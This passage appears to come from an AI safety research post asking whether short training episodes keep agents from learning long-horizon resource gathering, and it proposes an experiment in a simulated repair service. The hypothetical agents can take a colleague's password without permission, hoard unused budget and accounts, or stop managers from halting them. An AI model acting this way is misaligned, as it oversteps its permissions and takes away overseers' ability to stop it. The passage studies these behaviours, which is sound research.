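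None of the results above compares how much agents gather after training at different episode lengths. The indirect evidence favors the general-rule view for ordinary investments, such as building tools. Skill at short puzzles carried over to longer ones in the Sudoku experiments, varied training probably favors general strategies, and short tasks already reward many small investments. The evidence is much weaker for taking access or resources without permission, because training also teaches models what they may do. Short episodes probably offer some protection against slow strategies, but developers shouldn't count on it for capable models.

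### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would be to train copies of the same model at different episode lengths and then measure what they gather in runs of equal length. Simulating the work would keep the cost down. If 20 model calls represent an hour of work, a 2-hour episode takes 40 calls and a 50-hour episode takes 1,000.

The agent could run a simulated repair service that receives a steady stream of orders. In each run it would have several possible investments:

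- a tool that the agent may build, which takes an hour and speeds up work by 25%
- another employee's password, which takes just as long to obtain and helps just as much, but which the agent has no permission to use
- extra budget and accounts that don't help with any order in the run
- a way to prevent others from stopping the agent, in a service where managers occasionally do so.

The researchers would train different copies on 2-hour, 12-hour and 50-hour episodes. They would run this comparison twice, once with the same number of model calls for every copy and once with the same number of policy updates, because longer episodes mean either more computing or fewer updates. They would also train a second group at 2 hours on tasks where no investment is worthwhile, to see whether copies learn a general rule from small investments.

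Every copy would then do runs of 2, 12 and 50 hours, with accurate information about the time remaining. The main measurements would be the share of calls spent on each kind of investment and the amount of resources left unused at the end of each run.

If only the copies trained on longer episodes invest heavily in 50-hour runs, then longer episodes teach the strategy and short ones protect against it. If copies trained on 2-hour tasks also invest heavily, but only those for which small investments improved results during training, then they have learned a general rule from short tasks. If both 2-hour groups invest heavily, the tendency probably comes from earlier training, such as pretraining on human text. If copies keep gathering resources into the last few hours, when it can no longer help, that would suggest either a goal that extends beyond the run or poor planning.

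The permitted tool helps to distinguish restraint from lack of ability. A copy that builds the tool but leaves the password alone is staying within its permissions. A copy that neither builds the tool nor takes the password in a 50-hour run may just be bad at planning, and a more capable model with the same training might do both. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with models of several sizes.

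A first version could take less compute by using simple agents instead of language models. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes small neural networks that learned to remember where food was and to plan ahead in a simulated environment called ForageWorld, without any explicit planning method in their training. Researchers could add a food store that takes a long time to build, then vary the episode length across dozens of training runs. These agents would not be trained on text about saving or investing, so any rule they applied to longer episodes would have to come from their training in the environment.
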